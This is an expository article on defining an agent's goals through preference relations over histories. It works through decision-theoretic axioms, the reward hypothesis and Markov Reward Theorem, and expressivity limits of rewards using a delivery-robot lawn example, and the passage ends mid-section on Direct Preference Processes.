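# Specifying an agent's goals by preferences over histories

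## Histories, policies and preference relations

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model in conversation. Its designers must specify what counts as doing well. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting over many steps, they usually assign a numerical reward to each step and train the agent to maximize the expected total. In an older approach from decision theory, the designer supplies a preference relation, a statement of which courses of events are at least as good as which others, and may or may not derive numbers from it afterwards.

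### Goals as preferences

Early planning programs treated a goal as a condition that the final state of the world either meets or fails to meet. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) objected that this gives a planner no basis for choosing when several plans reach the goal or when none does. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get them soon or late, get few or many, or slip on a peel along the way. If it considers only whether it has bananas, it can end up with an outcome it likes less than going without.

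Wellman and Doyle took preference as basic and defined goals from it. A condition is a goal when any outcome that meets it is at least as good as the outcome that differs only in failing it. Whether a condition is a goal therefore depends on which features the description of outcomes lets vary separately. Wearing a raincoat is better in the rain and worse indoors, so it is not a goal if the description lets raincoat and rain vary separately. It becomes one if the description lets the raincoat vary only while its wearer is out in the rain. A list of goals determines only part of a preference relation. If one plan gets the bananas and another keeps the monkey dry, the list does not determine which plan is better.

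Wellman and Doyle allowed an outcome to be the whole history of the world over the agent's lifetime. Delgrande, Schaub and Tompits, in *A General Framework for Expressing Preferences in Causal Reasoning and Planning*, built a formal language for preferences over such histories. They define a history as an alternating sequence of states and actions, and a preference as a logical formula that is true or false of each pair of histories. One formula can express that a history in which the monkey eats soup at some point is at least as good as one in which it never does. Another can express that the monkey should have a spoon before it has the soup. This preference concerns the order of events, so the final state alone does not determine whether it was satisfied. The language does not require the resulting relation to be transitive, so a formula may rank one history above a second, and the second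 above a third, without ranking the first above the third.

### The robot and the lawn

A delivery robot makes the same short trip twice, each time either cutting across a lawn (L) or keeping to the pavement (P). It receives the same observation, o, before each choice, so the observation doesn't show which way it went the first time. A history is the sequence of observations and actions up to some step, and a trajectory is a history that runs to the end of the task. The robot has four possible trajectories, written LL, LP, PL and PP with the observations omitted.

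The environment and the policy together produce the trajectory. The environment fixes the probability of each next observation after each history; the policy fixes the probability of each action. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write the probability of a history o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ as a product over the steps i = 1, …, n:

∏ e(oᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) · π(aᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, oᵢ)

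Here e stands for the environment and π for the policy, and both may depend on everything that has happened so far. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, give a language model as a practical example. The user's messages are the observations, the model's replies are the actions, and the next message may depend on the entire conversation.

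Any randomness in the robot example comes from the policy, since the next observation is always o. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each trip produces each of the four trajectories with probability 1/4. A robot that tosses one coin before the first trip and then repeats the same route produces LL and PP with probability 1/2 each. Each robot crosses the lawn with probability 1/2 on each trip, so the two differ only in their distributions over whole trajectories.

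This task ends after two steps. For tasks with no fixed end, Bowling and colleagues compare the distributions over histories of length n that the policies produce. They count one policy as at least as good as another if its distribution is at least as good for every n from some point on. They also define the goal separately from the environment. If somebody fences off the lawn, only PP remains possible, but the owner still ranks PP and LL as before.

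### Four owners

Suppose it takes one minute to cross a lawn and two minutes to take the pavement. The first crossing does one unit of damage to the grass, and a second crossing over the same flattened strip does three more.

| Trajectory | Lawn crossings | Damage | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| LP or PL | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| LL | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Four owners could look at this table and want different things.

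- Fewest crossings: PP is best, LP and PL come next and are equally good, LL is worst. When chance enters, the lower expected number of crossings wins.
- Same route: LL and PP are equally good, and both beat LP and PL, perhaps because the neighbours like a predictable robot. When chance enters, the higher probability of repeating the route wins.
- Damage first: less expected damage is always better, and expected time matters only between options with exactly the same expected damage.
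- No exchange rate: damage and time both count, but the owner has no rate at which to trade one for the other. An option is at least as good as another only if it has no more expected damage and no more expected time. So LL, PP and the mixed routes are incomparable with one another, while LP and PL are equally good.

The fewest-crossings owner and the damage-first owner rank the four trajectories the same way, with PP above the mixed routes and the mixed routes above LL. They differ when choosing between LP for certain and a coin toss between PP and LL. The toss has one expected crossing, the same as LP, so the fewest-crossings owner is indifferent. But the toss has two units of expected damage and LP has one, so the damage-first owner prefers LP.

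This is why preferences have to rank distributions when chance is involved. Wellman and Doyle observe that without chance, each plan leads to one outcome, so a ranking of outcomes is also a ranking of plans. With chance, a ranking of outcomes doesn't fully determine the ranking of distributions, and assigning numbers that record only the order doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes this last point with a calculation that can be adapted to the lawn. The numbers 3, 1, 0 and the numbers 3, 2, 0 both put PP, LP and LL in the right order, but the coin toss between PP and LL averages 1.5, which is more than LP with the first set and less than LP with the second.

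### Properties of a preference relation

A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, where A and B are probability distributions over trajectories. A trajectory that is sure to occur is treated as a distribution that gives it probability 1. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) calls these distributions lotteries, and Wellman and Doyle's paper calls them prospects. The mixture pA + (1−p)C is the distribution that draws from A with probability p and from C otherwise. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold, A and B are equally good, written A ∼ B. If only A ≽ B holds, A is strictly better.

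A **preorder** is a relation in which everything is at least as good as itself, and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The second condition is called transitivity. It means that an owner who puts PP above LP and LP above LL must put PP above LL. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates a famous defence of transitivity with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. A dealer can trade her from A to C to B and back to A, leaving her thirty cents poorer, and then repeat the cycle. The defence assumes that she keeps finding each swap worth some payment, however much she has already lost. Other cases are awkward for transitivity, such as a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so each neighbouring pair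 seems equally good, yet someone who likes black coffee clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

A preorder is total, or complete, if it compares every pair, and partial if it leaves some pairs out. Two options are **incomparable** when neither is at least as good as the other, as LL and PP are for the owner with no exchange rate. This differs from being equally good. If LL and PP were equally good, making LL ten seconds quicker would make it better than PP, but for this owner the two remain incomparable. Schaub, Delgrande and Tompits, in a longer version of the planning paper, give this difference as a reason for working with preorders, which can represent both cases.

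Gaps in a person's preferences sometimes only show that the person has not thought the matter through. In other cases the considerations do not fit on one scale, as in the encyclopedia's example of whether to prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Many philosophers hold that rationality does not require an answer, though most decision theorists still require that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other conditions. If "preference" means only what an agent picks, preferences are automatically complete, because an agent facing a choice ends up doing something.

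**Independence** concerns mixtures. For every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1,

A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

If PP is better than LP, then "PP with probability 0.9, otherwise LL" must be better than "LP with probability 0.9, otherwise LL". Bowling and colleagues motivate this condition with two coins that have the same probability of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever that probability is, because the coins differ only in the prize for heads. Colaço Carr and colleagues call the same condition convexity.

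**Consistency** requires only one direction of independence. If A ≽ B, mixing both with C may turn the preference into a tie but never reverses it. Colaço Carr and colleagues separate the two conditions with a scenario of "unacceptable risk", which fits the lawn well. An owner might find any chance of LL unacceptable and, where there is one, look only at how large it is. She prefers PP to LP when both are certain, but finds them equally bad when each is mixed with a ten per cent chance of LL. Consistency holds because her preference has become a tie without reversing. Independence fails because LP is at least as good as PP after mixing but not before.

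**Continuity** is a condition about break-even points. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there must be some p between 0 and 1 for which pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. For the fewest-crossings owner, LP is exactly as good as an even toss between PP and LL. For the damage-first owner no such toss exists. To match LP's one unit of expected damage, a gamble must give PP with probability 3/4 and LL with probability 1/4. That gamble takes 3.5 minutes on average, LP takes 3, and so LP wins on time. Raise the chance of PP by any amount, however tiny, and the gamble wins on damage. The preference jumps from one side to the other with nothing in between. (Colaço Carr and colleagues use the name interpolation for this condition.)

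### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that these conditions mark out exactly the preferences that a single number can represent. In terms of trajectories: a preference relation on distributions is a total preorder with independence and continuity if and only if there is a utility u, a number for each trajectory, such that

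A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u under A is at least its expected value under B.

The utility is unique up to positive affine transformation.

Anyone who ranks distributions by expected utility automatically meets the conditions. A rough proof of the converse starts by assigning utility 1 to the best trajectory and 0 to the worst. By continuity, every trajectory in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is defined as the chance of the best in that gamble. By independence, replacing each trajectory in a distribution with its matching gamble leaves the distribution exactly as good as before. Every distribution is therefore as good as a single gamble between the best and the worst, in which the chance of the best equals the distribution's expected utility, and a larger chance of the best makes the gamble better.

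For the fewest-crossings owner, this gives a utility of 1 to PP, 1/2 to LP and PL, and 0 to LL. Both coin-tossing robots have an expected utility of 1/2, so this owner is indifferent between them. For the same-route owner, LL and PP have a utility of 1 and the mixed routes have 0, so the robot that tosses before each trip has an expected utility of 1/2 and the robot that tosses once has 1. No utility function represents the preferences of the other two owners, because the damage-first owner's preferences violate continuity, though no other axiom, and those of the owner with no exchange rate violate completeness.

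A positive affine transformation multiplies every utility by the same positive number and then adds the same constant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. She finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can then have utilities 0, 3/4 and 1. Multiplying each by four and adding one gives 1, 4 and 5, which represent her preferences equally well because Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Squaring the original utilities would keep the order of the cities but move Bangkok to 9/16, below the lottery's expected utility of 3/4. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are therefore meaningful, but the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary. This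 is also why we cannot tell from two people's utilities which of them would gain more from a trip to Cardiff.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) builds a general view of goals on this uniqueness result. It argues that a reward of 7, or a sequence of rewards 2, −1, 0, 4, means nothing until one connects it to a preference. The paper borrows the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. For example, an active sentence and its passive version differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, reward is the form of a goal, and the preference it represents is the meaning. Two utilities with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank everything in the same order.

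Form still matters in practice on this view. Some rewards let an agent compute good actions efficiently, step by step, while others with the same meaning may not. The designer must also choose how rewards should add up over time, because a preference does not determine this. The argument from uniqueness covers only preferences that meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, which excludes two of the four lawn owners. Abel and Ho also speculate, more broadly, that any account of goals relating to experience will reduce to some preference relation.

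### From a utility to a reward

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were thinking mainly of games and applied preferences to entire plays, as [*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*](#) notes.

That 2022 paper adds that many other tasks require judging the entire trajectory, not only the final state, and that some interactions never end. A trajectory utility handles the first difficulty, but it gives a single number after the last step, whereas rewards come at each step.

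Bowling and colleagues close the gap with one line. Let h be a history, t the next observation and action, and h·t the history with t added. Define the reward for t after h as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When these rewards are summed along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel. For two steps, the sum is [u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁·t₂) − u(t₁)] = u(t₁·t₂) − u(ε), where ε is the empty history. Since u(ε) is the same for every trajectory, the total reward ranks distributions exactly as the utility does.

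The formula also needs a utility for unfinished histories. Bowling and colleagues have one because their preferences cover finite histories of every length. Colaço Carr and colleagues rank only complete trajectories, so the designer may assign any utilities to the unfinished ones. In the same-route owner's case, if u is 0 for the empty history and after one step, the first trip earns nothing, and the second earns 1 if it repeats the first and 0 if it does not. If the utility of a single L is 5 instead, the first L earns 5, a second L earns −4, and a P after the L earns −5. The step rewards change, but LL still totals 1 and LP still totals 0. Abel and Ho discuss a closely related practice, reward shaping, in which a designer adds intermediate rewards as encouragement. A runner who rewards herself each time she gets faster must also penalise herself each time she gets slower, or she would do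 best by slowing down and speeding up again for ever.

Every preference that satisfies the four conditions has a reward, provided the reward may depend on the whole history. The same-route owner's reward for a second L is 1 after an L and 0 after a P, although the robot observes o both times, so whoever computes the reward has to remember the first trip. Over a long task this can mean remembering everything, which Bowling and colleagues point out an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to do. Their Markov Reward Theorem adds a fifth condition, under which a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action is enough.

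## When preferences over histories can be written as a reward

A Markov reward depends only on the latest observation and action. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms rely on Markov rewards because they make it possible to evaluate each step without using the whole history. This does not show that a Markov reward can express every goal.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues explain that if McCarthy and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

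Sutton's sentence is informal, so Bowling and colleagues replace each phrase with a mathematical assumption. Two of these assumptions appeared above: a goal is a preference relation on distributions over histories, and one policy is at least as good as another if its histories are eventually always at least as good. For the "cumulative sum", write t₁, t₂, … for the successive transitions, each consisting of one observation and one action. A policy's value after n steps is the expected value of

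r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

up to the nth reward. Here r is a Markov reward and γ(t) is a discount, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks everything after t. The hypothesis is true if, for every goal, some r and γ rank policies exactly as the goal does.

Here the discount may differ from one transition to the next, although designers usually fix one for the whole task. If the discount is always 1, the formula is the sum of the rewards. A discount of 0 marks the end of an episode, because later rewards don't count.

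The rule about what is eventually better lets the same definition cover tasks that never end. If one policy earns more per step on average, its running total must at some point overtake the other's and stay ahead. But some pairs of policies never settle. Suppose one robot's running total alternates between 1 and −1 for ever while another's stays at 0. Neither policy is then at least as good as the other, even though the goal ranks their histories at every length. Abel and Ho call the rule one natural choice among several. (David Abel is an author of both papers.)

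Bowling and colleagues also distinguish an agent's own goals, which they call subjective, from a designer's, which they call objective. With subjective goals, the reward is part of the agent's observation, or the agent can compute it from that observation. With objective goals, the designer holds the preferences and sends the reward from outside. The designer may observe more than the agent does. For example, the lawn's owner might have a camera that shows the state of the grass. Her preferences would then concern histories of what she sees, and the theorem below would apply to those histories. She multiplies each reward by the earlier discounts before sending it, so the agent only adds up what it receives.

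### Temporal γ-Indifference

Preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions can be written as a reward that may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward requires a further condition on how preferences behave over time. Bowling and colleagues derive this condition from the fact that a preference relation can express how much better one thing is than another, even though it contains no numbers.

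Suppose that A beats B by exactly as much as C beats D. In utilities,

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

Rearranging this so that both sides are sums, and halving them, gives

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C).

Each side is now the expected utility of a fair coin toss, so the utilities can drop out:

½A + ½D ∼ ½B + ½C.

Now suppose that A beats B by α times as much as C beats D. The same steps, with 1+α in place of 2, give

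1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ∼ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C.

To apply this to time, let t·A be the distribution that begins with the transition t and continues with a history drawn from A. Putting t in front of two possible futures should shrink the gap between them by a factor that depends on t but not on the futures. In other words, t·A should beat t·B by γ(t) times as much as A beats B:

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

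This is Temporal γ-Indifference. It must hold for every t, A and B, with each γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The owner who wants the fewest crossings satisfies the condition with a discount of 1, provided that she also judges unfinished histories by their crossings. With t = L, A = P and B = L, the condition requires her to find a fair toss between LP and L exactly as good as one between LL and P. She does, because both have one expected crossing. More generally, when the discount is 1 and two histories are equally likely, the owner doesn't mind which of them has t put in front of it, even if one is far better than the other. The probability of t is the same either way, and she doesn't mind the delay.

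### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and Temporal γ-Indifference if and only if expected utility represents it, with a utility of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),  u(ε) = 0,

where h is any history, ε is the empty history, r is a Markov reward and γ is the discount from the fifth condition. Applying the equation repeatedly gives the discounted sum above.

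The proof takes a few lines. The four conditions supply a utility u, and adding a constant makes u(ε) = 0. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Then put A = h and B = ε into Temporal γ-Indifference, take expected utilities and multiply by 1+γ(t):

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Since u(ε) is zero, this is the equation in the theorem. Conversely, the equation implies that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h. This difference is therefore the same for any two histories, and rearranging that equality gives the fifth condition.

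The proof is short because the fifth condition already has the same form as the conclusion. The theorem lets us test from the preferences alone whether a goal can be written as a Markov reward.

The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Unlike with utilities, adding a constant to the reward can change the preferences, because the constant is added again at every step. An extra point per step would make the owner who wants the fewest crossings prefer longer histories to shorter ones.

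Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds the reward from answers to preference questions. It works as follows:

1. List the empty history, every single transition t, and every transition repeated once, t·t.
2. Sort the list from worst to best by asking which of two items is better.
3. For each item, search for the gamble between the best and the worst that is exactly as good, halving the range of possible probabilities until the answer is close enough. That probability is the item's utility.
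4. Shift the utilities so that the empty history has 0, and read off r(t) = u(t).
5. Compute the discount from the repeated transitions. By the theorem, u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so γ(t) = (u(t·t) − r(t)) / r(t).

For the fewest-crossings owner, the list is ε, L, P, LL and PP. LL is worst, while ε, P and PP tie for best. L is as good as an even toss between best and worst, so the utilities after shifting are −1 for LL, −½ for L and 0 for the rest. This gives r(L) = −½, r(P) = 0 and γ(L) = 1. The last formula divides by zero for P, so finding γ(P) takes one more comparison. The owner finds PL exactly as good as L, so γ(P) = 1.

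The number of comparisons depends on the number of observation–action pairs, not on the length of the task. Sorting n items takes on the order of n log n comparisons, and n here is about twice the number of pairs. That is manageable for the lawn example but infeasible for a language model, where every possible user message is a separate observation.

### Why "same route twice" has no Markov reward

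The same-route owner ranks LL and PP equally and puts both above LP and PL. Suppose she had a Markov reward. The robot always observes o, so the reward has only two values, r(L) and r(P). The trajectories that begin with L have these totals:

LL: r(L) + γ(L)r(L)
LP: r(L) + γ(L)r(P)

She ranks LL above LP, so γ(L)[r(L) − r(P)] must be positive. Since a discount is never negative, r(L) must be greater than r(P). She also ranks PP above PL, so by the same calculation with L and P swapped, r(P) must be greater than r(L). These inequalities contradict each other, so no Markov reward represents her preferences, whatever the discounts.

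The proof uses only complete trajectories, so changing how she values unfinished ones would not change the result. She meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rationality.

A Markov reward can still give the owner a robot she likes. If r(L) = 1 and r(P) = 0, the best policy produces LL, one of her two favourites. Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that if the goal is just one particular deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it is enough. But a full ranking matters when circumstances change. Suppose a gardener fences off the lawn before the second trip, and the robot knows this in advance. The same reward now favours LP over PP, but the owner prefers PP.

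The algorithm above would not have detected the problem. It compares L, P, LL, PP and the empty history, but never LP or PL. If this owner is indifferent between a single trip and no trip, both rewards are 0 and every trajectory is rated equally good. The algorithm is meant for preferences already known to satisfy the five conditions.

### Discounts, memorylessness and additivity

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, was the first to analyse the field's usual objectives using decision theory. According to Bowling and colleagues, Pitis argued that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational, and gave conditions that justify varying the discount with state and action.

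The lawn example includes a simple case of this. Suppose an owner cares only about expected damage and, unlike the damage-first owner, ignores time. Choosing the pavement for the second trip saves three units of damage if the first trip was over the lawn, and one unit if it was on the pavement. With a constant discount γ, both savings would have to equal γ[r(P) − r(L)], so no constant discount works. A discount that depends on the first trip does work. If r(P) = 3, r(L) = 0, γ(L) = 1 and γ(P) = ⅓, the totals are 4 for PP, 3 for LP and PL, and 0 for LL, which is four minus the damage in every case.

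This solution fails if the owner also judges unfinished histories by their damage, as Bowling and colleagues' setting allows. Then a single P is as good as the empty history and a single L is one unit worse, so r(P) = 0 and r(L) = −1. LL can then total −4 only if γ(L) = 3, which means a first crossing triples the weight of later rewards, but a discount cannot exceed 1.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow exactly this kind of multiplier. They start from a weaker condition, memorylessness: what has already happened does not change which of two futures is better. In symbols, t·A ≽ t·B exactly when A ≽ B. (In their setting the futures must both start from the state that t leads to.) Preferences over futures are then the same with t in front as without it. Two utilities that represent the same preferences differ only by a positive affine transformation, so

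u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

for some positive multiplier m(t), which may be greater than 1. The damage-only owner has m(L) = 3 and m(P) = 1.

To get the ordinary undiscounted sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger condition, additivity. Suppose two gambles each have a branch of the same probability p that begins with the same past. Replacing that past with another one in both gambles must not change the preference between them, even if their remaining branches differ. This condition removes the multiplier m(t). A fair toss between h and nothing is as good as a fair toss between nothing and h. Additivity lets us put t in front of the first item in each toss, so a fair toss between t·h and nothing is as good as one between t alone and h. In utilities, r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 unless u(h) is zero.

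In some tasks, such as chess and freestyle swimming, only the end state matters, while in gymnastics and figure skating the whole performance counts. For goals that depend only on the end state, the utility of a trajectory is the difference between a number assigned to its final state and a number assigned to its initial state.

| Condition added to the four | Utility |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
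| Temporal γ-Indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Only start and end states matter | φ(end) − φ(start) |

Bowling and colleagues prove two theorems that connect these conditions to their own. Given the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, additivity is equivalent to Temporal γ-Indifference with every discount equal to 1. Memorylessness is equivalent to Temporal γ-Indifference with the upper limit on the discount removed. They state this second result for discounts of zero or more, but it holds only for positive discounts, which their proof assumes. If γ(t) = 0, all futures after t are equally good, so memorylessness would make them equally good without t as well. Memorylessness therefore rules out a zero discount, which is useful for ending an episode, unless all futures are equally good.

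Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh see this as a warning for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. If the observed person's preferences are not additive, the inferred reward may be a poor description of what the person wants.

### Sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from policies instead of histories. One way it states a goal is by dividing the deterministic policies of a known environment into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho explain that a reward expresses such a division when every acceptable policy has a strictly higher expected discounted total reward, from the start state, than every unacceptable one. The 2021 paper proves, with two types of counterexample, that in some environments there are divisions that no Markov reward expresses.

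In the steady-state type, the environment has a left and a right state, and the only acceptable policy takes action a₂ on the left and a₁ on the right. But an agent that takes a₂ on the left stays there forever, so a policy that takes a₂ in both states produces the same experience and the same total reward, despite being unacceptable. Bowling and colleagues reply that this division of policies is not a goal in their sense, because under their assumptions two policies that produce the same histories are equally good.

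Preferences over histories can still reflect an owner's reasonable concern about what her robot would do in an emergency that never happens. Histories can include emergencies, so in any environment where one has some chance of happening, these preferences can distinguish between two robots that would respond differently. Another reason Bowling and colleagues give for not starting from policies is that a goal that already specifies the right behaviour leaves the agent nothing to work out except how to carry it out.

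The entailment type is closer to the lawn example. An agent passes through two states, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each. If the agent takes a₁ in the first state, a₂ must be better in the second, and if it takes a₂ in the first, a₁ must be better. Under Temporal γ-Indifference, both comparisons depend only on which action is better in the second state considered alone, so they must have the same result. Bowling and colleagues therefore classify this as a violation of their fifth condition. That classification is correct, but it doesn't show that the goal is unreasonable. In follow-up work in 2022, Abel and colleagues removed the counterexample by adding information to the state.

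### Variance and human irrationality

Some goals penalize uncertainty. In Bowling and colleagues' example, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses an action worth 0 or 1. Suppose a fair coin decides the first reward, and the agent's score is its average total minus four times the variance of that total. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of ¼, so it scores 0.5. If it instead chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1 and it scores 1. This better policy has to remember the first reward. Under any Markov reward, at least one best policy needs no such memory, so no Markov reward can make this policy the only best one.

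Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to Temporal γ-Indifference and suggest adding the missing information to the state. That restores a reward with the same best policy, but that reward does not represent the goal, because the goal also violates independence. A guaranteed total of 1 scores 1 and a guaranteed total of 0 scores 0, so the first is preferred. Mixing each half and half with a total of 0 turns the first into a coin toss between 1 and 0, which has an average of ½ and a variance of ¼ and scores −0.5, while the second still scores 0. The preference has reversed, so no utility represents it, even with the missing information added to the state.

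A more familiar objection is that people are irrational. Experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Philip Johnson-Laird showed that people systematically depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, and that their theorem concerns goals that someone can express rationally. This defends the theorem against the objection but leaves open how many human goals the theorem covers.

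Bowling and colleagues give the example of a person who may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, once the 100 days have passed, prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. The theorem's utility cannot produce this switch, because with a positive discount, a hundred days of waiting shrink the difference in value between the two payments but cannot change which is worth more. Bowling and colleagues say that they do not specifically address hyperbolic discounting, a common model of such reversals in which value falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

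### An evolutionary critique

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) accept the theorem and use its conditions to say where biological goals fall outside it. They distinguish an organism's terminal goal of surviving and replicating from the instrumental goals that serve it, such as finding food or regulating temperature.

They argue that completeness fails for the terminal goal because evolution fills many niches, and nothing determines whether grass or a grasshopper is the better solution. But this is a comparison between organisms, and completeness, as Bowling and colleagues use it, concerns how one agent or designer ranks histories. A grasshopper could have complete preferences over its own future even if nobody can rank it against grass.

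Hamidi and Deacon argue that independence fails for instrumental goals. They concede that having many drives is not enough, since a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number. Their argument relies on drives that act as limits, as when an animal gathers as much food as possible while keeping its risk within a survival budget. The best policy may then be to forage with probability one half, whereas every reward has a deterministic best policy. This is a stronger argument, because Bowling and colleagues themselves show that such constrained goals can violate independence. But it holds only if the budget limits expected risk. Hamidi and Deacon base the budget on the lethal limits of physiological variables, and those limits apply to what actually happens to an animal, which a utility over histories can take into account.

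### Goals for the distribution of returns

In practice, most designers keep a fixed discount. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) ask what goals are possible in that setting if the designer may care about the whole distribution of the return (the discounted sum of rewards) and not only its average. They give the agent a running record called the stock, which starts at a value the designer chooses. At each step, the agent adds the latest reward to the stock and divides the result by the discount.

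Suppose the task is to collect exactly three apples, with a reward of 1 per apple and no discount. The designer sets the initial stock to −3 and scores the final stock c by f(c) = −|c|, so the best final stock is zero. With an initial stock of −2 or −5, the same agent would collect two apples or five. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this method to train a neural network to play the Atari game Pong, and a single trained agent could reach various specific scores on request.

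They also work out when an ordinary reward can replace a score of this kind. Without a discount, the reward is the change in f at each step. The first three apples earn 1 each and a fourth earns −1. This is the change-in-utility reward again, but the agent has to remember only the stock and not the entire history. With a fixed discount γ below 1, the function f must also satisfy

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

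for every c and some α between 0 and 1. The reason is that the stock is divided by γ at every step, so the agent sees its progress on a changing scale, and f has to rank outcomes the same way on every scale. The function −|c| passes with α = γ. The function −|c − 3| fails, although it describes the same wish, so the designer has to put the target into the initial stock and not into f. In tasks without a fixed end, f must also be free of jumps and of unlimited steepness.

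Homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature around a set point, fits this scheme with one stock for each variable. For a suitable choice of f, the resulting reward is the one Keramati and Gutkin designed by hand in 2011 to connect homeostasis with reinforcement learning. So a biological goal can involve regulation around a set point and still be written as a reward, provided the agent can keep track of the stocks.

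Even when a reward can express a goal, writing that reward may be harder than specifying the goal another way. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. Under the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy would have been acceptable even if it crashed 2000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

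They also prove that no reward can replace a goal that is not an expected utility, even with the stock as memory. Their example is a designer for whom any chance of a negative return is unacceptable, and all unacceptable options are equally bad. Her preferences violate independence, as did those of the owner who found any chance of LL unacceptable. In tasks with a fixed end and no discount, distributional dynamic programming can still find her an optimal policy. It improves a policy step by step while tracking the full distribution of returns, and it needs only a weaker condition than independence on how her preferences treat mixtures.

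## Optimal policies without a reward in the Direct Preference Process

Some preferences have no reward but still single out a best way to act, and Colaço Carr and colleagues set out to find which ones. They asked because developers already train robots and language models on people's comparisons, yet every guarantee of an optimal policy that the researchers knew of relied on two assumptions. The first is that a reward lies behind the comparisons, which the researchers call unrealistic and hard to verify. The second is that the next observation depends only on the current state and action, an assumption that fails in any conversation where the user remembers what was said earlier.

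### The process and its optimal policies

A Direct Preference Process has five parts:

1. a finite set of observations;
2. a finite set of actions;
3. a horizon T, the number of actions the agent takes before the task ends;
4. an environment, which gives the probability of the first observation, and of each later observation given the whole history and the latest action;
5. a preference relation on probability distributions over trajectories.

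Here a history starts and ends with an observation, so the agent sees the result of every action, including the last. The horizon is finite because people can only compare finite trajectories. Conditions on the preference relation are not part of the definition and come in later, as assumptions of the theorem.

Let D(π | h) be the distribution over complete trajectories when the history h has already happened and the agent follows the policy π from there. It satisfies

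D(π | h) = Σₐ π(a | h) Σₒ e(o | h, a) D(π | h·a·o),

where e is the environment and h·a·o is h with one more action and observation. Every trajectory in D(π | h) begins with h, so the past is still part of what the owner ranks.

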